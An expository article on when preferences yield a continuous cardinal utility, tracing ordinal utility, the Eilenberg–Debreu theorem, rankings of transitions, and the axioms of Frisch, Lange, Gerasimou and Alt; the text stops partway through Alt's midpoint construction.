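# When preferences determine a continuous cardinal utility: the axioms from Alt (1936) to Shapley (1975) and after

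## Ordinal utility and why it cannot measure differences

A utility function assigns a number to each thing a person might choose, with larger numbers for things the person likes better. On the ordinal reading, only the order of the numbers matters. Utilities of 7 and 3 show that the person prefers the first option, but the gap of 4 has no meaning. On the cardinal reading, a larger gap also means a larger improvement. Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians who followed him wanted a calculus of pleasure, which requires the cardinal reading. Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto rebuilt the theory of consumer demand without it, and by 1950 most economists had almost abandoned it (Caldini 2020, *On the notion of measurable utility*).

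A few writers asked instead what a person would have to be able to judge before cardinal numbers made sense. In 1936 the Viennese mathematician Franz Alt gave seven axioms under which someone who can rank changes from one alternative to another, as well as the alternatives themselves, has a cardinal utility. In 1975 the American game theorist Lloyd Shapley reached the same conclusion from three axioms, for alternatives that lie along a line. Both relied on a ranking of changes, which a ranking of alternatives alone does not supply.

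### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Let X be a set of alternatives, such as incomes, jobs or baskets of goods. The notation x ≿ y means that a person weakly prefers x to y, that is, likes x at least as much as y. If x ≿ y holds but y ≿ x does not, the person strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y. If both hold, x and y tie, written x ∼ y. The relation ≿ is a weak order when it is complete (for any x and y, at least one of x ≿ y and y ≿ x holds) and transitive (x ≿ y and y ≿ z together imply x ≿ z). Someone who cannot compare a career in law with a career in music violates completeness, and someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity. A weak order sorts the alternatives into classes of equally good things and ranks the classes.

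A utility function for ≿ is a function u from X to the real numbers such that x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Such a function always exists for a finite list of alternatives. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives a recipe for a list without ties. The first item gets any positive number, say 1. The second gets 1 + ½ if the person prefers it to the first, and ½ otherwise. An item that falls between two earlier ones gets their average, and so on. Because the recipe takes one item at a time, it also works for an endless list.

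When the alternatives are too many to list, a weak order may have no utility function. Suppose someone choosing between baskets of bread and wine prefers the one with more bread and, when the amounts of bread are equal, the one with more wine. A utility function u would need u(b, 1) > u(b, 0) for every amount of bread b, so some fraction would lie strictly between those two numbers. If b′ is larger than b, then u(b′, 0) > u(b, 1), so the fraction for b′ would be larger than the fraction for b. Every amount of bread would then have its own fraction. This is impossible, because the fractions can be listed one by one and the amounts of bread, which form a continuum, cannot.

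*Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) restates a theorem of the economist Gerard Debreu. A weak order on X has a utility function if and only if X contains a countable set D (one whose members can be put in a list, possibly an endless one) such that whenever x ≻ y, some d in D satisfies x ≿ d ≿ y. For bread and wine, D would need at least one basket for every amount of bread, so it could not be countable.

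### Continuity and the Eilenberg–Debreu theorem

Economists usually also want the utility function to be continuous, so that a small change in a basket changes its number only slightly and the problem of finding the best affordable basket is well behaved. The corresponding condition on preferences uses closed sets. A set is closed when it contains every point that its members come arbitrarily near. The incomes from 0 to 100, including both ends, form a closed set. The incomes below 100 do not, because 99, 99.9, 99.99 and so on come arbitrarily near 100, which is not in the set.

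Uyanik and Khan (2021) point out in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* that economists have given "continuous preference" several meanings. The two most common are equivalent for weak orders, so either can be used here. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, Debreu (1984) used the more compact one, which requires the set of all pairs (x, y) with x ≿ y to be closed. In terms of sequences, if xₙ ≿ yₙ for every n, and xₙ converges to x and yₙ to y, then x ≿ y. The bread-and-wine order violates this condition because (5 + 1/n, 0) is preferred to (5, 1) for every n, but (5, 1) is preferred to the limit (5, 0).

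In its modern form, the central theorem of ordinal utility is that a weak order ≿ on a connected and separable topological space X (a set with a notion of nearness) is continuous if and only if it has a continuous utility function.

Connected means, roughly, that X is in one piece. However we divide X into two non-empty parts, some point of one part has points of the other arbitrarily near it. If we divide the interval from 0 to 100 at 50, for example, the point 50 belongs to one part and the other part has points arbitrarily near it. The incomes from 0 to 40 together with those from 60 to 100 do not form a connected set, because every income in one interval is at least 20 away from every income in the other. Separable means that some countable set of points in X comes arbitrarily near every point of X. The fractions in an interval form such a set, as do the baskets with fractional quantities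 when there are finitely many goods.

Suppose x ≻ y. By continuity, the alternatives worse than x form an open set (one whose complement is closed), and so do the alternatives better than y. Together these sets cover X, because anything not worse than x is at least as good as x and therefore better than y. Neither is empty, since the first contains y and the second contains x. Because X is connected, two nonempty open sets that cover it must overlap, so some z satisfies x ≻ z ≻ y. The overlap is also open, so by separability it contains a member of the countable dense set. This proves Debreu's condition, with strict preference on both sides.

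The last step is to remove jumps. Apart from the best and worst classes, if there are any, the classes in the countable set have no first or last, and between any two lies another. A theorem of Georg Cantor's therefore lets us match them in order with the fractions between 0 and 1. Let u(x) be the smallest number that is at least as large as every fraction matched to something worse than x. This u respects the order, and it is continuous because the fractions leave no gaps between 0 and 1 where it could jump.

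The result took some time to reach economics. Economists had drawn indifference curves since Pareto and Irving Fisher and assumed that a utility function lay behind them. Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn, quoted by Uyanik and Khan, credited Herman Wold with first seeing, in 1943–44, that the existence of such a function needed assumptions. The topologist Samuel Eilenberg had already proved a version of the result in 1941 for preferences without ties. Debreu's 1954 paper allowed ties.

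The theorem's connectedness hypothesis can be weakened. *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* extends the existence result to separable spaces that fall into countably many connected pieces, which covers the case of two separate intervals of income. Separability is harder to give up. *The structure of useful topologies* cites a 1995 theorem of Estévez and Hervés that on every metric space (a space with a distance) that is not separable, some continuous weak order has no utility function at all.

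On a connected space, continuity can make either completeness or transitivity redundant. Eilenberg showed that a complete, continuous preference without ties must be transitive on such a space. David Schmeidler later showed that a transitive, continuous preference with at least one strict comparison must be complete. According to *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018), both properties are implicit in Debreu's version. An assumption that looks like a technical convenience can thus imply something about how people choose, which makes counting axioms harder than it seems.

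### What a representation theorem establishes

The Eilenberg–Debreu theorem is a representation theorem: it links a relation among things, here a ranking, to a relation among numbers. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, divide the work of such theorems into two problems, existence and uniqueness. (They write "connected" for what is here "complete", which has nothing to do with being in one piece.)

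The existence problem is to find conditions on the ranking that ensure it has a utility function. A condition is necessary if it holds whenever such a function exists. Completeness and transitivity are necessary because ≥ on the real numbers has both properties. Continuity of the preference is necessary for a continuous utility function because the inequality u(x) ≥ u(y) is preserved under limits. A set of conditions is sufficient if a utility function exists whenever they hold. Connectedness and separability help make the conditions sufficient, but connectedness is not necessary. A person who ranks three jobs has a utility function even though a set of three jobs is not connected.

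An ordinal utility function is unique only up to a strictly increasing transformation. Suppose u and v both represent ≿. Then u(x) = u(y) exactly when v(x) = v(y), so v(x) depends only on u(x), and we can write v(x) = f(u(x)). Since u and v both assign higher numbers to preferred alternatives, f is strictly increasing. Conversely, applying any strictly increasing f to a utility function gives another that represents the same preferences.

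### One preference, three verdicts

Ordinal utility cannot measure differences because any strictly increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences. For example, suppose incomes range from 0 to 100 and a person always prefers more. The functions √x, x and x² are all continuous and increasing over this range, so each is a continuous utility function for this person.

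| Utility function | u(0) | u(50) | u(100) | Step from 0 to 50 | Step from 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0 | 7.07 | 10 | 7.07 | 2.93 |
| x | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| x² | 0 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |

If utility is √x, where x is income, the first fifty units of income add more than twice as much utility as the second fifty. If utility is x, they add the same amount, and if it is x², the second fifty add three times as much as the first. Choices between two incomes cannot show which function is right, because all three rank every pair of incomes the same way.

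A preference ranking puts no limit on the ratio of two adjacent utility differences. Take any utility function u and three alternatives with utilities p < q < r. Keep every value up to q and replace each value t above q with q + 2(t − q). The new function represents the same preferences, and it is continuous if u was, but the difference between q and r has doubled while the difference between p and q is unchanged. Any other positive factor would work as well. The only exception is when the alternatives fall into just two indifference classes, because there is then only one difference.

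Marginal utility, the rate at which utility rises with a little more of a good, also depends on which utility function we choose. As income grows, it falls for √x, stays constant for x, and rises for x². Caldini accordingly calls the difference u(x) − u(y) well defined as a number but meaningless as a measure of how much better x is. The ratio of two goods' marginal utilities, which gives the rate at which the person would trade one for the other, is the same for every smooth utility function with a nonzero slope that represents the same preferences, because replacing u by f(u) multiplies both marginal utilities by the same factor, which cancels. The theory of demand needs only these ratios, so Pareto could do without cardinal utility.

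### Temperature, and what would pin the numbers down

Temperature scales have meaningful differences. To convert degrees Celsius to degrees Fahrenheit, multiply by 1.8 and add 32, so readings of 10, 20 and 30 become 50, 68 and 86. Equal steps of 10 become equal steps of 18, but ratios change, since 20 is twice 10 and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. Luce and Suppes call this an interval scale because both the unit and the zero are arbitrary. Age has a natural zero at birth, so only its unit is arbitrary.

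The conversion is a positive affine transformation, which replaces u by au + b with a > 0. The constant b cancels out of every difference, and a multiplies all differences equally, so the transformation preserves both the order of differences and their ratios. A cardinal utility is a utility function unique up to positive affine transformations. If we had grounds for choosing √x in the table, we could also use 3√x + 7, and the first step would still be 2.41 times the second.

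Caldini notes that people could once only rank things by warmth, which is ordinal information. The comparison with utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on games. Thermometry then produced a temperature scale unique up to unit and zero, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero. More information about heat narrowed the set of admissible scales, and utility would also need more information than a ranking to measure differences.

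Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) treats three possible sources of cardinal utility. One is preferences over lotteries. If a person finds 50 for certain as good as an even chance of 0 or 100, a utility function whose averages represent such preferences must put the utility of 50 halfway between the utilities of 0 and 100. Another is additivity across goods, where the value of a basket is a sum with one term for each good. The third is the frequency of choice. Someone who picks x over y nine times in ten, and z over w only six times in ten, may reveal a larger difference in utility between the first pair.

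Requiring utility to be additive adds no new choices to the ranking. For three goods, the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and its cube represent the same preferences. The utility is cardinal here because of the decision to admit only sums, and a critic may fairly ask why the sum, rather than its cube, should measure how much better one basket is than another.

The most direct source of information about utility differences is the judgement that the table left open, namely whether the person considers going from 0 to 50 a bigger improvement than going from 50 to 100. Such judgements can be used as data alongside the preferences. Hosoya (2021), in *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions on these judgements for the existence of a continuous utility function whose differences match them. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

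## Ranking changes instead of things

Someone who judges that going from 0 to 50 is a bigger improvement than going from 50 to 100 is comparing changes rather than things. Each change has a start and an end, so one comparison can involve four alternatives. For example, a person might think that moving from a rented room to a flat would improve her life more than replacing her bicycle with a car.

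### Transitions and utility differences

A transition [x,y] is the change from having y to having x. The end point comes first, so [50,0] is a rise in income from 0 to 50, and [0,50] is a fall from 50 to 0. An intensity ordering is a weak order on transitions. The notation [x,y] ≥ [z,w] means going from y to x is at least as great an improvement as going from w to z, with > for a strict ranking and = for a tie. The same ordering includes losses. For someone who prefers more income, [50,0] ranks above [50,50], which is no change, and [50,50] ranks above [0,50].

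An intensity ordering determines a preference between things. This derived preference ranks x at least as high as y when [x,y] ≥ [y,y], that is, when the change from y to x is at least as good as no change.

A difference representation is a function u such that [x,y] ≥ [z,w] exactly when u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w). Setting z = w = y makes the right-hand side zero, so [x,y] ≥ [y,y] exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Every difference representation is thus a utility function for the derived preference, but most utility functions for that preference are not difference representations. The functions √x, x and x² all fit a preference for more income, but the judgment [50,0] > [100,50] rules out x and x². Both √x and log(1 + x) are consistent with that judgment, and only further comparisons could decide between them.

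Anyone who accepts such judgements gives up only part of the ordinal view. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, split that view into three claims: utility functions merely represent preferences, preferences merely rank options, and choices merely reveal that ranking. The first two claims are both needed to make utility ordinal. An economist can accept that utility only represents preferences and still get cardinal utility, if preferences also rank transitions.

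### Pareto's remark and Frisch's axioms

Pareto, who did most to make utility ordinal, also raised the possibility of ranking transitions. Chipman (1998) translates the passage from Pareto's *Manual* in *The Contributions of Ragnar Frisch to Economics and Econometrics*. Pareto says that a man may know roughly whether passing from combination I to combination II pleases him more than passing from II to III. If he could judge this precisely enough, we could tell when the two steps please him equally, in which case passing from I to III would give him twice the pleasure of passing from I to II. Pleasure would then be a quantity, because we could count equal steps of it as we count equal lengths along a ruler.

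Pareto doubted that anyone could judge so precisely. According to Baccelli and Mongin, he brought up these comparisons only to exclude them from science.

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote down the first axioms for ranking changes. Baccelli and Mongin think he probably did not know Pareto's remark, while Bjerkholt and Dupont, in *Ragnar Frisch's Axiomatic Approach in Econometrics*, think it most likely inspired him. *Sur un problème d'économie pure* (Frisch 1926) describes a consumer's position by a list x of quantities of goods and considers small displacements from it, such as a little more bread and a little less wine. Its axioms come in two groups.

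One group of axioms concerns displacements from a single position x. The consumer can compare any two of them, the comparisons are transitive, and comparisons of very small displacements add up, so if p is better than q and r is better than s, then p and r together are better than q and s together. Frisch used these axioms to derive a marginal utility for each good at x. The sum, over all goods, of marginal utility times the change in quantity ranks the small displacements from x. Only the ratios of these marginal utilities have meaning, as in Pareto's theory of demand.

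The other group extends the same three axioms to displacements from different positions, so that the consumer can compare a little more bread when poor with a little more when rich. This let Frisch compare the sizes of marginal utilities across positions. He chose a reference position a and fixed the size of the marginal utilities there. At any other position x, he asked how far the consumer would have to move, in the direction of fastest improvement, to gain as much as from a given small move at a. If the consumer has to move twice as far, the marginal utilities at x are half as large. Transitivity ensures that comparing two positions directly gives the same result as comparing each of them with a.

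Only the unit remains free, and it may differ from person to person. Frisch doubted that any objective fact could determine how one person's unit compares with another's. He remarked that even if two people always agree on when to call something red, it does not follow that they have the same sensation.

Frisch's additivity axiom covers only infinitesimal displacements, so his axioms yield marginal utilities and not a difference representation. To get total utility, we would have to add up small gains along a path from one basket to another, and different paths can give different sums. Suppose the marginal utility of good 1 is 1 plus the quantity of good 2, and the marginal utility of good 2 is always 1. A consumer who starts with nothing and acquires one unit of good 1 and then one unit of good 2 gains 1 + 1 = 2. In the opposite order the gain is 1 + 2 = 3. These marginal utilities satisfy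 Frisch's axioms, but no function u has them as its rates of increase. Frisch recognized this difficulty and left the problem open.

His axioms had little influence at the time. Bjerkholt and Dupont suggest that the limited circulation of the journal was one reason.

### Lange's claim

In 1934 the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued from Pareto's passage that someone who can rank transitions as well as things has a cardinal utility. Henry Phelps Brown and Harro Bernardelli replied in the same journal within the year, and R. G. D. Allen, Frederik Zeuthen and Paul Samuelson followed. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* (Moscati 2012) dates the most intense phase of the debate to 1934–1938. Allen objected that a ranking of transitions has to come from introspection or questioning because acts of choice cannot express it. This objection concerns the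 evidence for such a ranking and does not challenge the mathematics.

The existence question is whether any function u has differences that match the person's ranking of transitions. If such a function exists, the uniqueness question is which others also match the ranking. Lange reasoned about utility functions from the start, so he assumed existence and addressed only uniqueness. Alt answered the existence question in 1936 with seven axioms.

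Baccelli and Mongin call Lange's sketch of a proof unsound, but his conclusion holds under the right conditions. Suppose u and v are both difference representations of the same intensity ordering, and the values of u fill an interval. Both functions represent the derived preference, so v = F(u) for some strictly increasing function F. Take any two values p < q in the interval, with midpoint m, and alternatives x, y and z with utilities q, m and p under u. Since q − m = m − p, the person ranks the transitions [x,y] and [y,z] as equal. The differences in v must then also be equal, so F(q) − F(m) = F(m) − F(p). Thus F sends the midpoint of any two values to the midpoint of their images.

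Substituting p = m − h and q = m + h turns the equation into F(m + h) − 2F(m) + F(m − h) = 0. If F is twice differentiable, dividing by h² and letting h go to 0 gives F″(m) = 0 at every interior point m, so F is a straight line.

Differentiability is unnecessary. Once we know F(p) and F(q), the midpoint property gives the value of F halfway between p and q, then at the quarters, the eighths and so on, and all these values lie on one straight line. Because F is increasing, every other value is squeezed between points on the line that are as close together as we like, so it must lie on the line too. Hence v = au + b with a > 0, so utility is cardinal.

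### Why three alternatives are not enough

The proof used the fact that, for any two alternatives, a third lies exactly halfway between them in utility. With only a few alternatives, there may be no such midpoint. Suppose a person ranks changes among three jobs, A, B and C, and consider two ways of assigning utilities to the jobs.

| | A | B | C | [B,A] | [C,B] | [C,A] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
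| u | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both functions put [C,A] first, then [C,B], then [B,A]. Both also give staying put the value 0 and each loss the negative of the corresponding gain, so u and v represent the same intensity ordering. They are not affine transformations of each other, because an affine transformation that keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 leaves every number unchanged. Any value above 2 for job C would give the same ordering. Ranking the jobs alone allowed any positive ratio of the upper step to the lower step, and ranking the changes only narrows this to ratios greater than 1.

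The economist Lionel Robbins, who defended ordinal utility, worried about a case of this kind. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* recounts that Robbins could say he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than a Holbein to a Munnings. Accepted doctrine held that utility is measurable if people can judge differences, so he seemed to have conceded that it is, but this one comparison is not enough to measure it. The values 0, 2 and 3 for the Munnings, the Holbein and the Rembrandt fit his ranking, and so do 0, 10 and 11. The word "far" might favour the second set, but an intensity ordering records only which difference is larger.

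Adding alternatives can determine the utilities up to unit and zero, if the new alternatives produce ties. If we add a job D with [D,B] = [B,A] and [C,D] = [D,B], the four jobs A, B, D and C must have equally spaced utilities. Setting A at 0 and B at 1 then puts C at 3. Unequally spaced utilities can also be unique in this sense. Four alternatives with utilities 0, 1, 2 and 4 are an example, because the step from 0 to 1 ties with the step from 1 to 2, and the step from 0 to 2 ties with the step from 2 to 4.

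Having infinitely many alternatives does not guarantee uniqueness. Suppose a person's possible incomes run from 0 to 10 and from 90 to 100, and u(x) = x. Adding 5 to the utility of every income in the upper range leaves differences within each range unchanged and increases every difference between the ranges by 5. The order of differences stays the same, because differences within a range are at most 10 and differences between the ranges are at least 80. No difference between the ranges equals a difference within one, so the ranking does not determine the size of the gap.

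Basu (1982), in *Determinateness of the Utility Function*, used this dependence on the domain to settle the dispute over Lange. He argued that Lange's claim was valid in the framework of the 1930s because writers implicitly assumed an unrestricted domain. If the transformation F has to preserve the order of differences between all numbers, including those that are not the utility of any alternative, then midpoints are always available. In modern theory the utility function is defined on a given set of alternatives, so some midpoints may be missing, and the claim is not true in general. Basu showed that it becomes true again when utility functions are continuous and the set of alternatives is a connected topological space, because a continuous function on such a set takes every value between any two of its values. The proof above needs continuity for only one of the two functions, since the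 other is then an affine transformation of it.

Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, recalls another observation of Basu's: when the values of u fill an interval, the ability to compare differences of utility implies comparisons of differences between differences, and so on without end. Gerasimou finds it implausible that anyone can tell how much more one improvement exceeds another than a third exceeds a fourth. The uniqueness of the representation fixes an answer to that question, but the person never has to supply it, because it follows from simpler judgements.

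### A ranking of changes without utility differences

A weak order on transitions need not have a difference representation. A transition is a pair of alternatives, so the theory of ordinal utility applies to transitions. If X is connected and separable, so is the set of all pairs from X. By the Eilenberg–Debreu theorem, for any continuous intensity ordering there is then a continuous function g of two variables such that [x,y] ≥ [z,w] exactly when g(x,y) ≥ g(z,w). Like any ordinal utility, g is unique only up to a strictly increasing transformation.

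In 1938 Samuelson examined the further condition g must satisfy to be a difference of utilities, which is additivity: g(x,z) = g(x,y) + g(y,z) for all x, y and z. Every utility difference satisfies it, because u(y) cancels. Conversely, if g is additive, let u(x) = g(x,o) for any fixed alternative o. Additivity gives g(x,o) = g(x,y) + g(y,o), so g(x,y) = u(x) − u(y). Any increasing transformation of g represents the same ordering, so utility differences can represent the ordering exactly when one of these transformations is additive. For example, g(x,y) = (x − y)³ is not additive, but its cube root, x − y, is.

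An ordering that has an additive g must satisfy Concatenation: if [x,y] ≥ [x′,y′] and [y,z] ≥ [y′,z′], then [x,z] ≥ [x′,z′]. This follows from adding the two inequalities between utility differences. The condition is natural for lengths, since two longer rods placed end to end reach further than two shorter ones. Samuelson, whom Gerasimou quotes, saw "absolutely no a priori reason" why a person's ranking of changes should obey it, and called it an "arbitrary restriction".

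Gerasimou gives an example with four alternatives, a, b, c and d, in descending order of preference. The person ranks the six improvements as follows:

[a,d] > [b,d] > [a,c] > [a,b] > [b,c] > [c,d].

Each improvement from one alternative to the next is larger the higher up it occurs. If utility differences represented the ordering, the two upper steps together, from c to a, would therefore have to exceed the two lower steps, from d to b. But the person ranks [b,d] above [a,c]. Perhaps d is so bad that getting two steps away from it counts for more than the two steps taken separately. The ranking is still a weak order. The numbers 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent the improvements, with 0 for staying put and negative numbers for losses.

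Swapping two neighbours in this ranking, so that [b,c] comes above [a,b], gives an ordering that satisfies Concatenation but still has no difference representation. A representation would require u(a) + u(d) > u(b) + u(c), because [a,b] > [c,d], and also the reverse inequality, because [b,d] > [a,c].

Continuity and a connected set of alternatives do not remove the problem. Suppose a person with income measured on a scale from 0 upwards ranks transitions by g(x,y) = (x − y)(x² + y²). This function is continuous, it rises as the end point x rises, and it changes sign when x and y change places. Now compare the incomes 0, 4, 6 and 7:

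- g(7,6) = 85 and g(4,0) = 64, so [7,6] > [4,0].
- g(7,4) = 195 and g(6,0) = 216, so [6,0] > [7,4].

If differences in u represented this ordering, [7,6] > [4,0] would mean u(7) − u(6) > u(4) − u(0). Rearranging gives u(7) − u(4) > u(6) − u(0), which contradicts the person's other judgement, so no such function u exists.

Gerasimou's response was to keep g and drop additivity. His theorem, in an article that *Simple preference intensity comparisons* (2021) records as published in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, starts from three axioms:

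- **Weak order:** the ranking of transitions is complete and transitive.
- **Reversal:** if [x,y] ≥ [z,w], then [w,z] ≥ [y,x]. The greater the gain from a change, the greater the loss from undoing it.
- **Consistency:** x is weakly preferred to y exactly when [x,z] ≥ [y,z], for every z. A better end point makes for a better change from the same start.

For a finite set of alternatives, these axioms give a function g that represents the intensity ordering and satisfies g(x,y) = −g(y,x). Reversal implies that all the transitions [x,x] tie and that the losses below them mirror the gains above them. We can therefore construct g by giving the transitions [x,x] the value 0, numbering the classes of gains 1, 2, 3 and so on upwards, and numbering the classes of losses −1, −2, −3 and so on downwards.

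This g also satisfies what Gerasimou calls lateral consistency. If the person weakly prefers x to y and y to z, then g(x,z) is at least as large as both g(x,y) and g(y,z). Consistency gives [x,z] ≥ [y,z] because x is at least as good as y. It also gives [y,x] ≥ [z,x] because y is at least as good as z, so [x,z] ≥ [x,y] by Reversal. However, g(x,z) need not equal g(x,y) + g(y,z). On a connected metric space, adding the continuity axiom makes g continuous.

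The 2019 text states Consistency in one direction only: if [x,z] ≥ [y,z], then x is weakly preferred to y. That is enough only when no two alternatives tie. If x and y tie and both are better than z, the one-way condition still allows [y,z] > [x,z], which violates lateral consistency. The axiom has to hold in both directions, as in the list above.

Without additivity, g is only ordinal, so an improvement with the value 6 is not twice as great as one with the value 3. A cardinal utility requires the stronger form, and Gerasimou measured how much stronger it is by counting the possible intensity orderings for small sets. The table below gives his counts, leaving out orderings with ties between changes from one thing to another.

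| Alternatives | Weak order, Reversal and Consistency | Weak order, Reversal and Concatenation | Difference representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 384 | 336 | 240 |
| 5 | 92,160 | 39,120 | 13,680 |

With three alternatives the columns agree, because the only things to settle are the order of the alternatives, which has six possibilities, and which of the two adjacent steps is larger. With five, only about 15 per cent of the orderings that satisfy Gerasimou's axioms have a difference representation. He sees the counts as partly vindicating Samuelson, who had called the additive form "infinitely improbable". The counts show that the difference form is a substantial assumption, but they give every logically possible ordering the same weight. If people judge a change by first sensing how good each thing is and then comparing the gaps, all their orderings will fall in the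 last column, however small its share.

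## Alt's seven axioms of 1936

Gerasimou's counts show how much we assume when we represent a ranking of changes by differences in utility. Almost forty years before Shapley, Franz Alt tried to write down all of those assumptions in a nine-page German article, *Über die Meßbarkeit des Nutzens* (1936), or "On the Measurability of Utility". He gave seven conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for utility to be measurable, and left open whether they hold.

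### The Vienna setting

Alt belonged to the Mathematical Colloquium that Karl Menger, a mathematician and the son of the economist Carl Menger, had run in Vienna since 1928. Leonard's *From Austroliberalism to Anschluss* (2006) lists Kurt Gödel and Olga Taussky among the other members, and Alfred Tarski and John von Neumann among the visitors. Some of them worked on paring down systems of axioms. When Abraham Wald first visited Menger in 1927, he said he had been reading David Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry* and thought he could improve it by dropping some postulates and relaxing others.

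Not all Viennese economists welcomed mathematics. In 1927 Menger lectured to them on why people refuse certain gambles with an infinite expected gain. Hans Mayer, who edited the *Zeitschrift für Nationalökonomie*, disliked the paper and advised him not to publish it. The journal published it in 1934 at the urging of Oskar Morgenstern, who had become managing editor in 1930. Morgenstern also directed the Austrian institute for research on the trade cycle, which the Rockefeller Foundation helped to fund. In his 1935 report to the foundation, he mentioned lectures and seminars by Menger and Alt. Alt's article came out in the *Zeitschrift* the following year.

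### What Alt meant by measurable

Alt began with a person whose trades we can watch. If she gives up basket a for basket b, we can require that her utility function assign b at least as high a number as a. Many functions will meet this requirement, however many trades we watch. Alt called utility measurable if we can narrow these functions down until fixing the values of two baskets leaves only one. This is cardinal utility for one person at one time.

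The alternatives in Alt's article are baskets of n goods, each infinitely divisible, so a basket is a list of n nonnegative quantities. Alt did not count this as an axiom, but his proof depends on it because the set of such baskets is connected.

### The seven axioms

Alt wrote transitions with arrows, starting point first. The table below restates the axioms in the notation used here, with the end point first.

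| Axiom | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| I | For any baskets x and y, exactly one of these holds: x ≻ y, y ≻ x, or x ∼ y. | Ordering |
| II | For any transitions [x,y] and [z,w], exactly one of these holds: [x,y] > [z,w], [z,w] > [x,y], or [x,y] = [z,w]. | Ordering |
| III | In both rankings, strict comparisons and ties are transitive, ties are symmetric, and nothing ranks above itself. | Ordering |
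| IV | For every z, x ≻ y exactly when [x,z] > [y,z], and exactly when [z,y] > [z,x]. | Consistency |
| V | If [y,z] > [y′,z′] and [x,y] ≥ [x′,y′], then [x,z] > [x′,z′]. Two ties give a tie. | Additivity |
| VI | If yₙ converges to y, then y inherits any of these rankings that holds for every yₙ: yₙ ≿ z, [z,yₙ] ≥ [u,z], or [yₙ,x] ≥ [z,yₙ]. The same goes for the reverse rankings. | Continuity |
| VII | If z ≻ y ≻ x, there is a chain of equal steps that starts with x and y and ends at some xₖ with [y,x] > [z,xₖ]. The same goes for chains of losses. | Archimedean |

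The first three axioms make the rankings of baskets and of transitions between them weak orders. Someone who cannot rank a basket with more bread against one with more wine violates Axiom I. Axiom II is easier to violate, since a person may prefer three loaves to two, and two bottles to one, without knowing which change is the greater improvement. Alt thought that economists who rejected measurable utility often still relied on II. Anyone who states the law of diminishing marginal utility has already accepted I and II, because saying that a second loaf adds less utility than the first means comparing two transitions.

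Axiom III requires, among other things, that indifference be transitive. Suppose a person never notices one extra gram of bread. She is indifferent between 500 grams and 501, between 501 and 502, and so on, but she strictly prefers 1,000 grams to 500. Transitivity can fail in the same way when she compares transitions from one basket to another that are almost equally great. Alt wrote Axiom III as six clauses and stated each once for baskets and once for transitions, so the theorem has more than seven conditions.

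Axiom IV links the two rankings. Under its first half, the consistency axiom, a better end point makes a greater improvement from the same start. A person violates it if she prefers five bottles of wine to four but, when she has none, would regard a gift of four as the greater improvement because a gift of five would embarrass her. Under the second half, the better the basket someone starts from, the smaller her improvement in reaching a given one. A person violates this if she prefers decent wine to poor wine but regards moving to a great wine as a greater improvement from the decent one, because drinking it has taught her what to taste for.

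Axiom V is a strict form of concatenation. If a person counts her second loaf as a greater gain than her first, and her third as a greater gain than her second, V requires her to rank the change from one loaf to three above the change from none to two, because each part of the first change is greater than the matching part of the second. But if two loaves are just enough to feed her family, she may well rank the two changes the other way, which is the pattern in Gerasimou's four-alternative example. Samuelson called this axiom arbitrary two years later.

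A jump in utility can violate VI. Imagine that each bottle of wine adds one unit to a person's utility, and that reaching 12 bottles adds another five because it completes a case. Her preference between quantities of wine is continuous, since she always wants more, but her ranking of changes in quantity is not. With 25 bottles, her utility is 30. For any quantity just short of 12, going from there to 25 is worth about 18 and getting there from nothing is worth about 12. At exactly 12 bottles, the first change is worth 13 and the second 17. The comparison flips at the limit, which VI forbids. The utility just described is still a difference representation of her preferences, so VI is necessary only for a continuous representation.

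Alt's Axiom VI is weaker than the general form of the continuity axiom. Only one basket varies, and one of the two transitions always ends at the basket where the other begins.

Axiom VII concerns what Alt called an equidistant chain and later writers call a standard sequence, in which every step is an equally great improvement. However small the first step from x to y, enough repetitions must bring us within one step of any better basket z. Someone who compares changes first by the bread gained, and by the wine only when the bread is equal, violates this axiom. Let x be an empty basket, y one bottle of wine, and z one loaf. The chain continues with two bottles, three bottles and so on, but the change from any of these to the loaf is still a greater improvement than the first bottle. Alt admitted that the axiom is hard to grasp. He compared it with the Archimedean axiom for numbers, and took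 it to mean, in essence, that any two goods are commensurable.

### The theorem

Alt proved that if a person's rankings of baskets and of transitions satisfy axioms I to VII, then some continuous function f represents both rankings. The values of f rank the baskets, and the differences between those values rank the transitions. Any other function g that represents both rankings has the form g = af + b, with a > 0 unless all baskets tie. Alt did not need to assume that g is continuous, because any function that represents both rankings must be.

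Conversely, anyone whose preferences have a continuous difference representation satisfies all seven axioms. For Axiom VII, this depends on the goods being divisible. If three jobs have utilities 0, 1 and 3, a difference representation exists, but a chain of equal steps from the first job through the second stops there, two steps short of the third. With divisible baskets, a continuous f takes every value between any two of its values, so the chain can continue until it reaches or passes any given basket.

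### From equal steps to a scale

Alt built the scale from midpoints. Suppose y ≻ x. Let one set contain every basket z for which the step from z to y is at least as great as the step from x to z, that is, [y,z] ≥ [z,x]. Let a second set contain every z with [z,x] ≥ [y,z]. The first set contains x and the second contains y, by axiom IV. Every basket belongs to at least one of the sets, by axiom II, and both sets are closed, by axiom VI. Because the baskets form a connected set, the two sets must overlap. Any z in both satisfies [z,x] = [y,z], so it lies halfway between x and y.

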